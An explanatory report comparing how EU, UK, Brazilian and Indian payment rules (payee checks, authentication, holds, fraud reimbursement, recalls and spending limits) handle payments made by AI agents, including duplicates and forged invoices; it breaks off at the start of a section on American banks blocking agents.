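Payee verification became compulsory in the euro area on 9 October 2025, and it covers ordinary euro transfers as well as instant ones. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and account number belong together. If they almost match, the payer's bank shows the payer the name on the account. If they do not match, it warns the payer that the money may go to somebody else. The check is free, and the bank must repeat it for each new transfer, even to a payee the customer has paid for years. The bank checks a standing order only once, when the customer sets it up.

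This should catch a forged invoice that gives a thief's account number under the timber supplier's name. It won't catch a second payment of the same invoice or a wrong amount, and it won't help if the thief has invented a supplier and opened an account in its name.

The check only produces a warning, because the Regulation forbids banks from using it to stop the payer going ahead. A payer who ignores the warning will usually have no claim on the bank for money that went to the wrong account. If the payment went to the wrong account because the bank failed to do the check properly, the bank must refund it without delay. If the agent uses a payment initiation service that supplies the account number itself, that service must make sure the number is correct and compensate the bank if it does not.

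A person will need to deal with some warnings. A supplier may have sold its unpaid invoices to a finance company and printed that company's account number on them, sometimes without telling the customer. The staff said that the payer should receive a warning in this case too. An agent may be unable to tell such an invoice from a forged one, and the best check is probably to phone the supplier on a number the company already had. The treasurer can make that call only if the warning reaches them. The staff treat a person whom the account holder has authorised to make payments as the payer for this purpose, but they were not asked about software. If the bank sends its warning to the agent at 02:00 and the agent goes ahead with the payment, the bank has arguably done its duty even though nobody at the company has seen the warning.

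Companies can also decline the check for orders they submit in bulk. Declining it seems unwise when an agent has compiled the file from invoices it read by itself.

### Limits that the customer sets

A customer can ask the bank to cap the amount sent by instant payment, either per payment or per day. The Regulation does not entitle the furniture maker to both, so it has to choose. A cap per payment would let the agent pay the timber invoice repeatedly, while a daily cap of €20,000 would stop the second payment but also block legitimate invoices on a busy day. The cap covers every channel the company can use for instant payments, so the agent cannot avoid it by switching from a payment file to the bank's app.

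Customers who do not ask for a cap may not have one. SEPA Instant used to have a ceiling of €100,000 per payment. The staff concluded that banks could no longer limit instant payments alone, so any limit a bank sets must be the same for instant and ordinary transfers. FedNow's default limit of $100,000, by contrast, protects customers who have never thought about setting one.

The customer can raise or remove the cap at any time, with immediate effect. Banks asked whether they could impose a waiting period, since a thief with the customer's login would lift the cap first. The staff allowed this only if the customer chooses it and can cancel it at once. A company that relies on the cap to restrain an agent should therefore make sure the agent cannot change it.

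### Strong customer authentication and payments by agents

The 2015 directive requires strong customer authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment. The payer must prove their identity with at least two independent elements from different categories. The three categories are something only the payer knows, something only the payer possesses and something the payer is. A password and a registered phone would meet the requirement, as would a registered phone and a fingerprint.

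For payments over the internet, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, which is called dynamic linking. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, the payer sees the amount and payee, and the authentication produces a code that is valid only for that amount and that payee. For a batch, the code covers the total amount and the payees.

Dynamic linking suits human approval well because it ties each authentication code to a specific amount and payee. If a treasurer authenticates a payment of €18,400 to a timber supplier, neither a faulty agent nor a thief can use the code to send €184,000 or to pay someone else. But the code proves only that the treasurer saw an amount and a name, and a treasurer who clicks through forty payments without checking them still produces a valid code for each.

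Whether an agent may rely on an earlier authentication to make payments is disputed. The argument in favour starts from the directive's rule that a payer may consent to a series of payments, in whatever form the payer and the bank have agreed. On this view, a treasurer could authenticate once, approve a mandate such as "listed suppliers, up to €20,000 each", and leave the individual payments to the agent. However, consent and authentication are separate requirements. The mandate may well be valid consent, but the authentication code has to be specific to an amount, and the amounts had not been set when the treasurer signed the mandate.

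A company could also give the agent credentials and let it authenticate by itself. This fits the definitions poorly, because a password that the treasurer shares with an agent is no longer something only the treasurer knows, and customers have a duty to keep their credentials safe. The company could argue that the credentials belong to it and that, as a legal person, it always acts through somebody or something else. This argument is stronger for a business than for a consumer, whose fingerprint is theirs alone. Still, the wording favours the stricter reading, that each payment needs its own authentication unless an exemption applies.

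The exemptions leave an agent more room than this suggests.

| Exemption in the Delegated Regulation | Condition | Would it cover the €18,400 timber payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee | The payer has put the payee on a list at the bank, with strong authentication | Yes |
| Recurring payment | The same amount to the same payee, authenticated when the series begins | Only if every invoice is identical |
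| Low value | At most €30, with a cap on the running total or number of payments | No |
| Low risk | At most €500, at a bank with a very low fraud rate | No |
| Secure corporate process | A dedicated system for businesses that the authorities consider equally secure | Yes |

The exemption for trusted payees comes closest to a mandate. A person approves the supplier once, and the agent can then pay it without a new authentication. The exemption has no limit on the amount, so the company would also need a cap. The corporate exemption suits a treasury agent connected directly to its bank. It may be the most important of the five, because it depends on the security of the whole process and does not require anyone to check each payment. The payer always starts an instant transfer, so it cannot use the route available for cards, where a merchant can collect later payments under an agreement that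 the customer authenticated once.

These exemptions all allow a bank to skip authentication but do not require it to. Banks have good reason to be careful, because if a bank does not require strong authentication and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, a consumer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. Businesses can agree to different terms. A bank that lets a consumer's agent pay without a fresh authentication therefore takes on some of the risk that somebody hijacks the agent, and will probably want a say in which agents its customers use.

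### Getting the money back through a recall

If a bad payment goes through, the furniture maker can ask its bank for a recall, and its chances depend partly on how soon somebody reviews the payment. Suppose the agent pays the timber invoice twice on a Tuesday. The company's bank has ten banking business days, until the Tuesday two weeks later, to request a recall on the ground of duplication. If it waits until the last day, the answer may take another three weeks, arriving five weeks after the payment. If the treasurer checks the agent's payments only at the end of the month, the ten-day deadline may have passed. The company can still make a request in its own name, but that always requires the supplier's consent. An honest supplier will consent, but one that is insolvent or in dispute with the company may not. Reviewing payments weekly would leave enough time to request a recall for duplication,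 which is the stronger ground.

If the account number was wrong, the 2015 directive also requires the payer's bank to make reasonable efforts to recover the money and the payee's bank to cooperate. If they fail, the payer can demand in writing the information needed to bring a legal claim, which normally includes who received the money. The payer's bank may charge for its efforts if the contract allows it.

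### The new Payment Services Regulation

The European Union is about to replace much of the 2015 directive with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation must then be signed and published, and its rules will apply in stages 18 to 21 months after publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*). If it is published in January 2027, banks will work under the present rules until at least July 2028.

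In 2024, Commission staff noted that Parliament and the Council were discussing whether banks should be able to block a payment on suspicion of fraud. In November 2025, Parliament announced that the two had reached a political agreement, which it said would require the payee's bank to freeze payments that it finds suspicious. This would resemble acceptance without posting on FedNow, and would give a compliance officer time to review a payment, which the ten-second rule now prevents. The payer's bank is better placed to notice that an agent is behaving strangely, so it matters more whether that bank can refuse a payment or delay it. If it could refuse, its software could reject the payment within seconds and an employee could talk to the treasurer before the company sends a new order. A power to delay would let the employee decide on the original order instead.

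The new law will also extend the name check to every transfer and require banks to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. Refunds are due within 15 business days, subject to conditions. The provision is written for customers who believed the fraudster themselves. If the fraudster's message deceives an agent while its owner is asleep, the bank may well argue that nobody tricked the customer.

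## UK Faster Payments: holding suspicious payments and reimbursing victims

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay an instant payment for several days while staff investigate suspected fraud. That month, Britain also began requiring banks to reimburse consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. Neither rule gives payers a right to revoke a payment, so the British system shows how far holds and compensation can make up for irrevocability.

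### When a Faster Payment becomes irrevocable

Faster Payments has carried near-instant transfers between British banks since 2008. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* contain the same revocation rules as the European Union's 2015 directive, so once a bank has received an immediate payment order, the payer normally needs the bank's agreement to revoke it.

British law gives banks much more time than European law to carry out a payment order. The money normally has to reach the payee's bank by the end of the next business day, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Most payments arrive far sooner, but British law sets no ten-second limit. A bank can therefore take a few hours to question an order for any reason, unless it has promised its customer a faster service.

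Suppose the furniture maker is in Leeds and its agent misreads one digit of the timber supplier's account number. The £18,400 goes to a stranger, and the law treats the payment as correctly executed because the bank followed the number it received. As in the European Union, the company's bank must still try to recover the money with the other bank's help. Confirmation of Payee, a name check that the largest banking groups introduced from 2020, might have prevented the mistake.

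If the agent pays the right supplier twice, the company has less help recovering the money. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require the bank to attempt recovery when the payer supplied an incorrect account number, but here the number was correct. The bank may ask for the money back as a service to its customer, but the company depends mainly on the supplier's honesty or on a legal claim against the supplier.

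### The power to delay a suspicious payment

*The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* allow the payer's bank to delay a payment if it has established "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone other than the payer committed fraud or dishonesty that led to the order. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It can then hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receipt, but only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to make the payment.

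If the furniture maker's agent orders a payment on a Monday morning, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to find grounds for suspicion and until the end of Friday to investigate. The Treasury describes the extension as 72 hours, but weekends make it longer, so the bank could hold an order received on a Wednesday until the end of the following Tuesday.

The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful. It must do so as soon as possible, and no later than the end of the business day after it received the order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment firms, adds in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that a bank will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time, for example by phone. The bank should release a payment as soon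 as it is satisfied, and may not make a policy of waiting until the fourth day. During the delay, the money stays in the payer's account and earns interest, but the payer cannot spend it.

A bank that delays a payment must cover any interest and charges its customer incurs because of the delay, even if the bank was right to be suspicious and never sends the money. If the timber supplier charges the furniture maker a late fee, the bank must reimburse it. The bank does not have to compensate for wider losses, so if the supplier sells the timber to somebody else in the meantime, the furniture maker probably bears that loss.

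The power covers sterling payments within the United Kingdom that the payer has authorised and started, so it excludes card payments. Banks may choose whether to use it. Businesses above the smallest size can also agree with their bank to opt out, which seems a poor choice for a company whose AI agent pays invoices unattended.

A hold does not restore the payer's right to revoke the order. If the company discovers on Wednesday that the held payment was a mistake, it still needs the bank's agreement to cancel. The bank is unlikely to insist on sending money its customer no longer wants to pay, but an agent working through a payment initiation service may have more trouble. Firms told the FCA that these services could not cancel a delayed payment and might wait four days to learn what had happened to it. The FCA did not require banks to notify the services of a delay. An agent that receives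 no confirmation could pay the supplier by another route, and the supplier would be paid twice if the bank then released the first payment.

### Why an agent's mistake may not justify a long hold

The legal test concerns dishonesty by another person. If an agent pays an invoice twice or adds a zero to the amount, the bank cannot use the power to hold the payment, even if the mistake is obvious, because nobody has committed fraud. The power would apply if a thief had sent a forged invoice, since the 2024 Regulations do not distinguish between fraud that deceives the customer and fraud that deceives the customer's software.

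The bank often won't know which of these has happened. It may see only that a company which normally pays suppliers during office hours has sent forty payments at two in the morning. According to the FCA, an unusual payment is at first only a reason to ask questions, and is not necessarily suspicious. Reasonable grounds require "an objective factual foundation", which can include the results of fraud-detection software. The time of the payments would not be enough on its own, but a report that other customers had lost money to the receiving account probably would be.

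Banks also cannot use this power to review every payment an agent makes. The Treasury ruled out using it against whole categories of transactions, and the FCA expects banks to treat orders from payment initiation services like orders from customers unless the banks have objective, documented reasons not to.

However, under the ordinary time limit the bank still has until the end of the next business day to execute any order, which is long enough for an employee to phone the treasurer about the forty payments. If the treasurer recognises a duplicate, the company and the bank can agree to cancel it. The call is also likely to work better than it does for many victims of fraud, because the treasurer may never have heard from the fraudster. When a customer trusts the fraudster, bank staff have to persuade them otherwise, which they call "breaking the spell". The 2024 Regulations let the bank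 and its customer agree on how the bank gives notice of a delay, so the company should name a person to receive it rather than an inbox that the agent handles.

The British approach therefore gives a person time to review a few suspicious payments without slowing the others, while Europe's ten-second rule leaves no time for review once the bank has the order. But in the UK the bank decides which payments to hold, and it has less reason to look for a company's bookkeeping errors than for fraud, because it may have to reimburse part of a fraud loss.

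### Compulsory reimbursement since October 2024

In an authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives someone into approving a payment, for example with a forged invoice or a false investment. Because the victim approved the payment, the right to a refund for unauthorised payments does not apply. Many large banks used to reimburse victims under a voluntary code, with uneven results. In 2023, banks in the code reimbursed 68% of the money their customers lost, while other payment firms reimbursed 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which commissioned that study, made reimbursement compulsory for payments over Faster Payments from 7 October 2024. The Bank of England introduced similar rules for CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments.

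Individuals, small charities and microenterprises qualify for reimbursement. A microenterprise has fewer than ten employees and, broadly, a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. The furniture maker, with its treasurer and finance manager, is probably too large. In that case, its bank would have no duty under this scheme to refund any of the money if a forged invoice deceived its agent.

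The payer's bank must normally reimburse the victim within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that the PSR first proposed a cap of £415,000 and lowered it after the industry objected. Frontier found that the lower cap still covered more than 99% of reimbursable claims in full. The payee's bank bears half the cost, which gives it a reason to look for criminals among its own customers.

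Victims have 13 months to report the fraud. A bank can refuse to pay if the customer did not take enough care, for example by ignoring warnings or not reporting the fraud promptly, but this exception does not apply to someone whose vulnerability made them less able to protect themselves. The rules also exclude international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and disputes with genuine sellers about the quality or delivery of goods, including goods bought by a consumer's AI agent.

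### Claims, refunds and losses

The latest official figures (PSR, 2026) cover the scheme's first 18 months, to 31 March 2026. Consumers made about 438,300 claims, and banks judged about 301,500 of them reimbursable. Victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money in the reimbursable claims. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35. They rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless.

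The 88% figure excludes claims that banks judged to be outside the scheme, so a typical victim's chance of a refund is lower. Other measures include more of the losses from these claims.

| Share reimbursed | Source | Losses that the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | PSR, October 2024 to March 2026 | Claims that banks judged reimbursable |
| 65% | Frontier Economics, after the scheme began | All confirmed APP fraud against consumers over Faster Payments, including some that the scheme excludes |
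| 61% | UK Finance, 2025 | APP fraud across a wider range of payments and accounts |

Frontier puts the share before the scheme at 54%, so there has been a real improvement, but a smaller one than readers might infer from the 88% alone. The starting point is uncertain, because the PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2026) gives 60% for pre-scheme cases that banks closed in 2024. Frontier's figures for individual firms still range from 21% to 94%, partly because firms keep records differently.

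The payer's bank recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims from the criminals, and recovered nothing in 72% of those claims. Banks paid most of the refunds out of their own funds. This is the clearest evidence that a payment system can protect payers without making payments reversible, as long as someone else bears the loss.

People disagree about whether the scheme has also reduced fraud. Seers reports for Reuters that total APP losses rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, based on data from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Frontier found that the monthly value of such fraud over Faster Payments was 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023. Both can be right, because UK Finance counts a fraud when a bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the payment happened. Victims of false investments can take 18 months to realise they have been defrauded, so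 many of the losses in UK Finance's 2025 figures probably date from before the scheme. Frontier's figures also miss recent frauds that nobody has reported yet, and it draws no conclusion about slow-moving scams.

Frontier's best evidence that the scheme itself reduced fraud is that the firms most exposed to reimbursement costs improved most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This fits the idea that making banks reimburse victims makes them more careful, though firms with unusually high rates might have improved anyway. One firm told Frontier that the prospect of reimbursement was the main reason it invested in new controls, including a way to hold risky payments and release them later. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast, but it introduced several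 controls at once, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the holds.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) accepts that victims are better off but argues that reimbursement does not stop the fraud, and calls for online platforms to do more. Some criminals may also have moved to payments that the scheme does not cover, such as international ones. Losses from international APP fraud rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier calculates that if the scheme caused that whole increase, its net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier thinks the true figure is probably positive, because fraud would likely have grown without the scheme.

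### When the fraudster deceives the agent

The scheme protects a consumer whom a criminal has "manipulated, deceived or persuaded" into authorising a payment. Suppose a homeowner lets an AI agent pay tradespeople up to £3,000 each, and a thief emails a forged invoice for £2,400 in a plumber's name. If the agent shows the homeowner the invoice and the homeowner approves the payment, this is ordinary APP fraud, and the bank should reimburse at least £2,300.

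If the agent pays by itself overnight, the bank can argue that nobody deceived the homeowner, who knew nothing about the invoice. The homeowner can answer that the agent acts on their behalf, so deceiving it amounts to deceiving them, and that the money went to someone they never meant to pay. The bank's argument fits the scheme's wording better, but reimbursing the homeowner would better serve its purpose, since the two banks can detect the thief's account equally well whether a person or a program sent the money.

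The homeowner could instead claim that the payment was unauthorised, because the mandate covered only real tradespeople. Banks refund almost all victims of unauthorised fraud, according to UK Finance (2026). But the bank may reply that the homeowner consented in advance to any payment within the limit. If the bank wins both arguments, the homeowner gets nothing, because the payment counts as authorised under the mandate and the homeowner was not deceived into authorising it.

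| What goes wrong | Can the bank hold the payment for up to four business days? | Would the scheme reimburse a consumer? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a genuine invoice twice or pays too much | No | No |
| A forged invoice deceives the customer, who approves the payment | Yes, with reasonable grounds for suspicion | Yes, subject to the limits and exceptions |
| A forged invoice deceives the agent, which pays within its mandate | Yes, with reasonable grounds for suspicion | Unclear |
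| A thief steals the agent's credentials and sends a payment | Not under this power, which covers only authorised payments | No, but the customer can claim a refund for an unauthorised payment |

Human approval thus has a different legal effect in Britain than in the United States. An American who approves a payment to a fraudster may lose the chance of a refund under Regulation E, while a British consumer who does so is covered by the reimbursement scheme. A British homeowner who approves forged invoices without reading them closely might even be better protected than one whose agent checks them carefully but is fooled once.

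The homeowner could also be refused a refund under the duty to take care. If the agent ignores a warning that the plumber's name does not match the account, the bank may say that the homeowner ignored it. Banks rarely reject claims on this ground, and some told Frontier that the exception was hard to use. However, one firm used it in more than a quarter of cases, so the refund could depend on where the homeowner banks.

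### What the regulators have asked about agents

The FCA's *Regulatory Priorities* (2026), a report for payment firms published in March, contains one sentence on payments by agents. In it, the FCA commits to considering, as part of its work with the Treasury, "whether change or development of regulation is needed" to support them. Payment Expert (2026), a trade publication, took this to mean the FCA might rewrite payments regulation. That goes further than the FCA's wording, which mentions neither authentication nor liability. Still, the law firm Browne Jacobson notes that the FCA had never before raised AI agents in its supervisory messages to these firms.

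HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which opened on 14 July, was more specific. The Treasury acknowledged that the 2017 Regulations predate modern AI and may not fully accommodate agents, and asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments needed updating. These questions are relevant to the homeowner whose agent exceeds its mandate. The Treasury did not specifically ask who should pay when a fraudster deceives an agent that stays within its mandate, although respondents were free to raise it.

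Other proposals in the consultation could matter as much to agents. The government has committed to removing the detailed rules on strong customer authentication from legislation so that the FCA can write rules that focus on results. The FCA could then decide that a customer who has authenticated a mandate does not have to authenticate each payment under it. European law allows this only through exemptions.

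The Treasury also wants to give payment initiation services a new right relating to variable recurring payments, a series of payments whose amounts and timing can differ. One option would require a bank to accept a mandate for the whole series when such a service asks. If the bank also enforced the limits in the mandate, the homeowner's £3,000 limit would apply even if the agent was faulty. The limit would cap what a thief could take in one payment, though it would not stop payment of the forged £2,400 invoice.

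The consultation closed on 6 October. Later that month, Buckingham Capital Consulting (2026), which advises payment firms, wrote that nothing had yet changed for these firms. The Treasury has said that after the consultation it will explain in more detail how it will carry out the reforms, and that changes to the existing rules will come through secondary legislation.

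## Pix and UPI: returns after settlement and spending limits set in advance

Brazilian banks can take fraud proceeds back from the payee's account without the payee's consent. In India, an account holder can set a spending limit once and let another person, or an AI agent, pay within it. Both arrangements let payments proceed without a person approving each one, but they protect against different losses.

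### How a fraud claim works on Pix

Brazil's central bank launched Pix in November 2020, and people and companies used it for almost 80 billion payments in 2025, according to the bank's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2025). The Special Return Mechanism (MED), which began in 2021, lets the payee's bank return a payment by debiting the payee's account. The central bank's guide for banks, *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*, tells them to write this power into their contracts and turn away customers who refuse it.

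Suppose the furniture maker is in São Paulo, and on a Friday evening its agent pays R$18,400 on a forged invoice. A manager notices at nine on Saturday morning and complains to the company's bank. Since October 2025, banks have had to give individuals a button in their app for making such complaints, but the guide does not require banks to offer one to companies.

The payer's bank must open a claim at once, without first judging whether the complaint is true or asking for a police report. Opening the claim should take no more than 30 minutes in 95% of cases. The claim can cover a payment up to 80 days old. The central bank's directory of Pix accounts then notifies the payee's bank, which must immediately block the disputed amount, or the whole balance if the account holds less. If more money arrives during the investigation, the payee's bank blocks that too, up to the amount in dispute.

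The payee's bank has seven calendar days to decide whether its customer committed fraud. If it finds fraud, the furniture maker's bank must request the money within 72 hours or the claim lapses. The payee's bank should then take no more than six hours to return whatever it has blocked. The manager could therefore wait a little over ten days for the money.

In Brazil, a complaint alone is enough to freeze the money, whereas a British bank needs grounds for suspicion before it can hold a payment for days. The Brazilian rule is faster, but an honest payee can lose the use of the money for a week or more. Some buyers also make false claims. In September 2026, Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix* reported that the central bank had extended the deadline for contesting a fraudulent return from 30 to 80 days, to protect merchants from a scam that cost them money twice.

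A payer gets only one claim per payment, even if the bank cancels that claim. Letting an agent open claims by itself would be unwise, since a mistaken one could use up the company's only claim for that payment.

In Brazil, if the thief's account is empty, neither bank has to pay the victim from its own funds, whereas British banks must reimburse many victims. However, a Brazilian bank becomes liable if it rejects a claim that turns out to be genuine. The payer's bank is also liable if the other bank accepts a genuine claim but the payer's bank then fails to ask for the money.

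### Following the money through further accounts

At first, banks could block money only in the first account that received it, so a thief could defeat the mechanism by moving the money on. A later version, MED 2.0, traces the money through further accounts. According to the timetable in Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026), it became compulsory on 2 February 2026, but the deeper tracing was not due until 11 May. Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026) reports that the central bank later confirmed the deeper tracing had been running since 11 May.

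Suppose the thief sends R$10,000 of the furniture maker's money to an accomplice and spends the other R$8,400 on phones from an honest shop. An algorithm maps these payments, and the directory notifies the accomplice's bank and the shop's bank as well as the thief's. Each bank blocks the money it can find and investigates its customer. The accomplice's bank should confirm the fraud and return what is left of the R$10,000. The shop's bank should release the R$8,400, because the mechanism does not take money from sellers who acted in good faith.

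The tracing also covers transfers between two accounts at the same bank. However, banks return money only from accounts linked to the original account by an unbroken chain of payments. If the thief's bank wrongly decides its customer is innocent, the directory also cancels the claims further down the chain. The directory requests the money from one bank at a time, starting with the first, so a return from four banks can take up to 24 hours.

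### How much money comes back

In 2025, banks recovered on average 9.3% of the value that payers contested, according to Banco Central do Brasil's October 2025 presentation *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução*, which described the mechanism's effectiveness as limited. At that rate, the furniture maker would get back about R$1,700 of its R$18,400. Some of the contested payments were presumably not fraudulent, so fraud victims may recover a somewhat higher share.

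The 9.3% figure also predates the deeper tracing, which should raise it. In March 2026, Banco Central do Brasil was still developing indicators of the new version's effectiveness. The tracing will probably help most when victims complain quickly.

Payers made 2.5 million requests in 2023, according to central bank data in *Estudo Golpes com Pix* (2024) by Silverguard, a Brazilian anti-fraud company. Silverguard now projects almost 39 million disputes for 2026, according to InfoMoney's *Brasil fechará 2026 com quase 39 milhões de contestações de Pix* (2026). Disputes would then have risen from about one per 17,000 payments to one per 2,000, using 2025 payment volumes for the later figure. The two totals may not measure quite the same thing, and the button in banks' apps has made it much easier to complain, so fraud has probably grown much less than disputes.

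### The precautionary block

If the payee's bank suspects fraud when a payment arrives, it can credit the money and block it for up to 72 hours while it investigates, without waiting for a complaint. It must return the money if it confirms the fraud and release it otherwise. Until September 2025 banks could block money this way only in individuals' accounts, but they can now do it in companies' accounts too, which matters for forged invoices.

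Once software flags a payment, a person has days to investigate it, as with acceptance without posting on FedNow. Banco Central do Brasil recommends that banks set their software to automatically block incoming payments for customers with many fraud markers, which are records that other banks can see. A customer whose money is blocked by mistake can send back the full amount so that the payer can pay another way.

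The block could save the furniture maker's money before anyone at the company wakes up. But the company can't request it in advance, and a thief using a new account with a clean record may not trigger it.

### When the agent itself makes the mistake

The mechanism does not cover payers' own errors. The guide excludes payments to the wrong recipient, repeated payments to the same recipient and payments that the payer regrets. It doesn't mention AI agents, but an order that the furniture maker's agent sends with the company's permission is almost certainly the company's order. If the agent pays the timber supplier twice, the company has no claim. It can still ask the supplier to return the extra payment, since anyone who receives a Pix payment can return all or part of it within 90 days, for any reason, through the app or online service they use to make payments.

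A bank that receives one order but sends it twice, or sends the wrong amount, can ask the payee's bank to return the excess. The payee's bank has 48 hours to check the request and debit its customer's account if the money is there. The legal consequences of two identical payments of R$18,400 can therefore depend on whether the company's agent or the bank's software duplicated the order. A company should keep a record of every order its agent sends so that it can prove which was at fault.

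Brazil's rules deal better than Britain's with a fraudster who deceives only the AI agent. The Brazilian test is whether the payee committed fraud, and it applies even if the payer authorised the payment with a password or fingerprint. On this wording, it should not matter whether a false invoice deceived a person or a program.

The mechanism also covers cases where a seller takes the money and sends nothing, or something completely different. It doesn't cover late delivery, poor quality or a slightly different model. If an agent buys the wrong kind of timber from an honest supplier, the company has to settle the matter with the supplier or in court.

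The central bank has left integrating payment initiation services into the mechanism until 2027 or later. For now, a customer whose agent works through one of these services has to complain to the bank that holds the account, which may be slower if the customer normally deals only with the agent.

### Permission in advance on Pix

Brazil also lets payers authorise payments in advance. Under Pix Automático, which began in June 2025, a payer authorises a company once to collect recurring payments, whose amounts can vary. The payer gets a notice when each payment is scheduled and another when it goes through, and so has time to spot a wrong amount. If the payer's bank sends a payment that does not match the authorisation, it must refund the payer from its own funds within 24 hours and can then try to recover the money from the payee.

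This is stronger protection than the fraud mechanism offers, because the refund does not depend on how much is left in the payee's account. It would suit a monthly software subscription better than a purchasing agent, since the payee starts each payment and payments must follow a fixed schedule.

Brazilians can also let software move money between their own accounts under rules they have agreed to in advance, for example to cover an overdraft. A company's treasury agent can do this unattended with little risk, because money sent to the wrong account is still in one of the company's own accounts. The company might pay some interest or miss a payment, but it would not have to ask anyone to return the money.

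Other limits apply whether or not an agent initiates the payment. Individuals can send no more than R$200 per payment and R$1,000 per day from a device they have not registered with their bank. A consumer's agent that logs in from a remote server might well fall under these limits. Since September 2025, Pix has also rejected payments above R$15,000 from institutions that the central bank has not authorised or that connect through an outside technology provider. The R$18,400 timber payment would fail at such an institution no matter how many managers had approved it.

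An agent with low spending limits would still be useful to a household. In 2025, 71% of Pix payments were for R$100 or less, according to Banco Central do Brasil.

### UPI Circle and Reserve Pay

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI, where payers normally enter a PIN for each payment. In August 2024, NPCI introduced UPI Circle, which lets an account holder delegate payments to someone else, such as a relative or domestic employee.

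With partial delegation, the delegate starts a payment, and the account holder approves it by entering the PIN before it executes. With full delegation, the delegate can complete payments without the account holder's PIN, up to limits that at launch were ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 per month for each delegate. NPCI often revises its limits, so anyone setting up an agent should check the current ones.

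An agent stuck in a loop could make three payments of ₹5,000 within a minute, but the monthly limit would stop the fourth. A household might accept that risk to avoid approving every grocery order. A furniture maker could not buy much timber within these limits and would have to use partial delegation, which means approving each payment.

Reserve Pay, which NPCI launched in October 2025, also restricts where the money can go. The user enters a PIN to reserve a sum for a particular merchant, and the merchant can then take several payments from it without the user entering the PIN again. The money stays in the user's account until the merchant takes it, so if the user reserves ₹3,000 for a grocer and the agent spends ₹1,200, nobody has to refund the other ₹1,800.

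A thief who tricks the agent with a false invoice cannot draw on the money reserved for the grocer. But the reserve doesn't restrict which groceries the agent buys, so an agent that misreads a recipe could spend all ₹3,000 on the wrong ingredients.

### Letting ChatGPT pay

In October 2025, NPCI, OpenAI and Razorpay, an Indian payments company, announced a pilot in which users could shop and pay inside ChatGPT. The first merchants included the online grocer BigBasket and the mobile operator Vi. Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank also took part.

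The pilot used Reserve Pay. The user sets aside an amount of money for a chosen merchant and authorises this with a PIN. The user then leaves the individual purchase to ChatGPT, which can find products, put together an order and pay for it from the reserve.

The companies announced the pilot at its start, with no results on mistaken orders, disputes or losses. Groceries and phone bills are also an easy test, because the merchants are well known and the sums are small. Good results on these purchases would be weak evidence about whether an agent should pay a company's suppliers unattended.

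### A proposal to delay some payments

In February 2026 the Reserve Bank of India, which regulates UPI, announced that it would publish a discussion paper on making digital payments safer. The two possible measures it mentioned were delaying the credit to the payee for some payments and requiring extra authentication for groups such as older people.

A delay would be more useful to users of AI agents if the payer could cancel during it, because an agent's owner could then stop a duplicate payment as well as a fraudulent one. If only the bank could stop the payment, and only for fraud, the delay would work much like Brazil's precautionary block and would not help with an honest mistake. To be practical, a delay would also have to apply only to payments above a minimum amount, since few shops would hand over groceries before the money arrived.

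### What each design would catch

| What goes wrong | Fraud claim on Pix | UPI Circle, full delegation | Reserve Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an honest supplier twice | No claim | Succeeds if both payments are within the limits | Succeeds if the reserve covers both |
| The agent pays a thief's forged invoice | Returns whatever banks can still find | Caps the loss | Stops the thief from using another merchant's reserve |
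| The agent buys the wrong goods from an honest seller | No claim | Caps the loss | Caps the loss at the reserve |
| The agent keeps paying in a loop | No claim unless the payee is a fraudster | Stops at the monthly limit | Stops when the reserve runs out |

The Indian limits apply whether a thief or a bug causes the payment, and however long it takes anyone to notice. The Brazilian mechanism can help with much larger payments, but only after a fraud, and in 2025 it recovered less than a tenth of the money in dispute. A company making large payments could not rely on it instead of checking them first.

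None of the three would reliably stop a second payment of a genuine invoice. Software that compares each new order with the invoices already paid could catch most of these duplicates without involving a person. A manager is more useful when the records conflict, for instance when a supplier sends two invoices for the same amount and it is unclear whether it made two deliveries.

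## American banks' refusal to let outside agents move money

A year after India began a pilot in which ChatGPT could pay from a reserved sum, several of the largest American banks refused to let outside agents move their customers' money. Most did so by blocking agents from logging in. An agent that signs in with a customer's password can do nearly everything the customer can, so the refusal covers both irrevocable instant payments and ordinary bill payments and transfers into the customer's own savings.

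### What each firm announced

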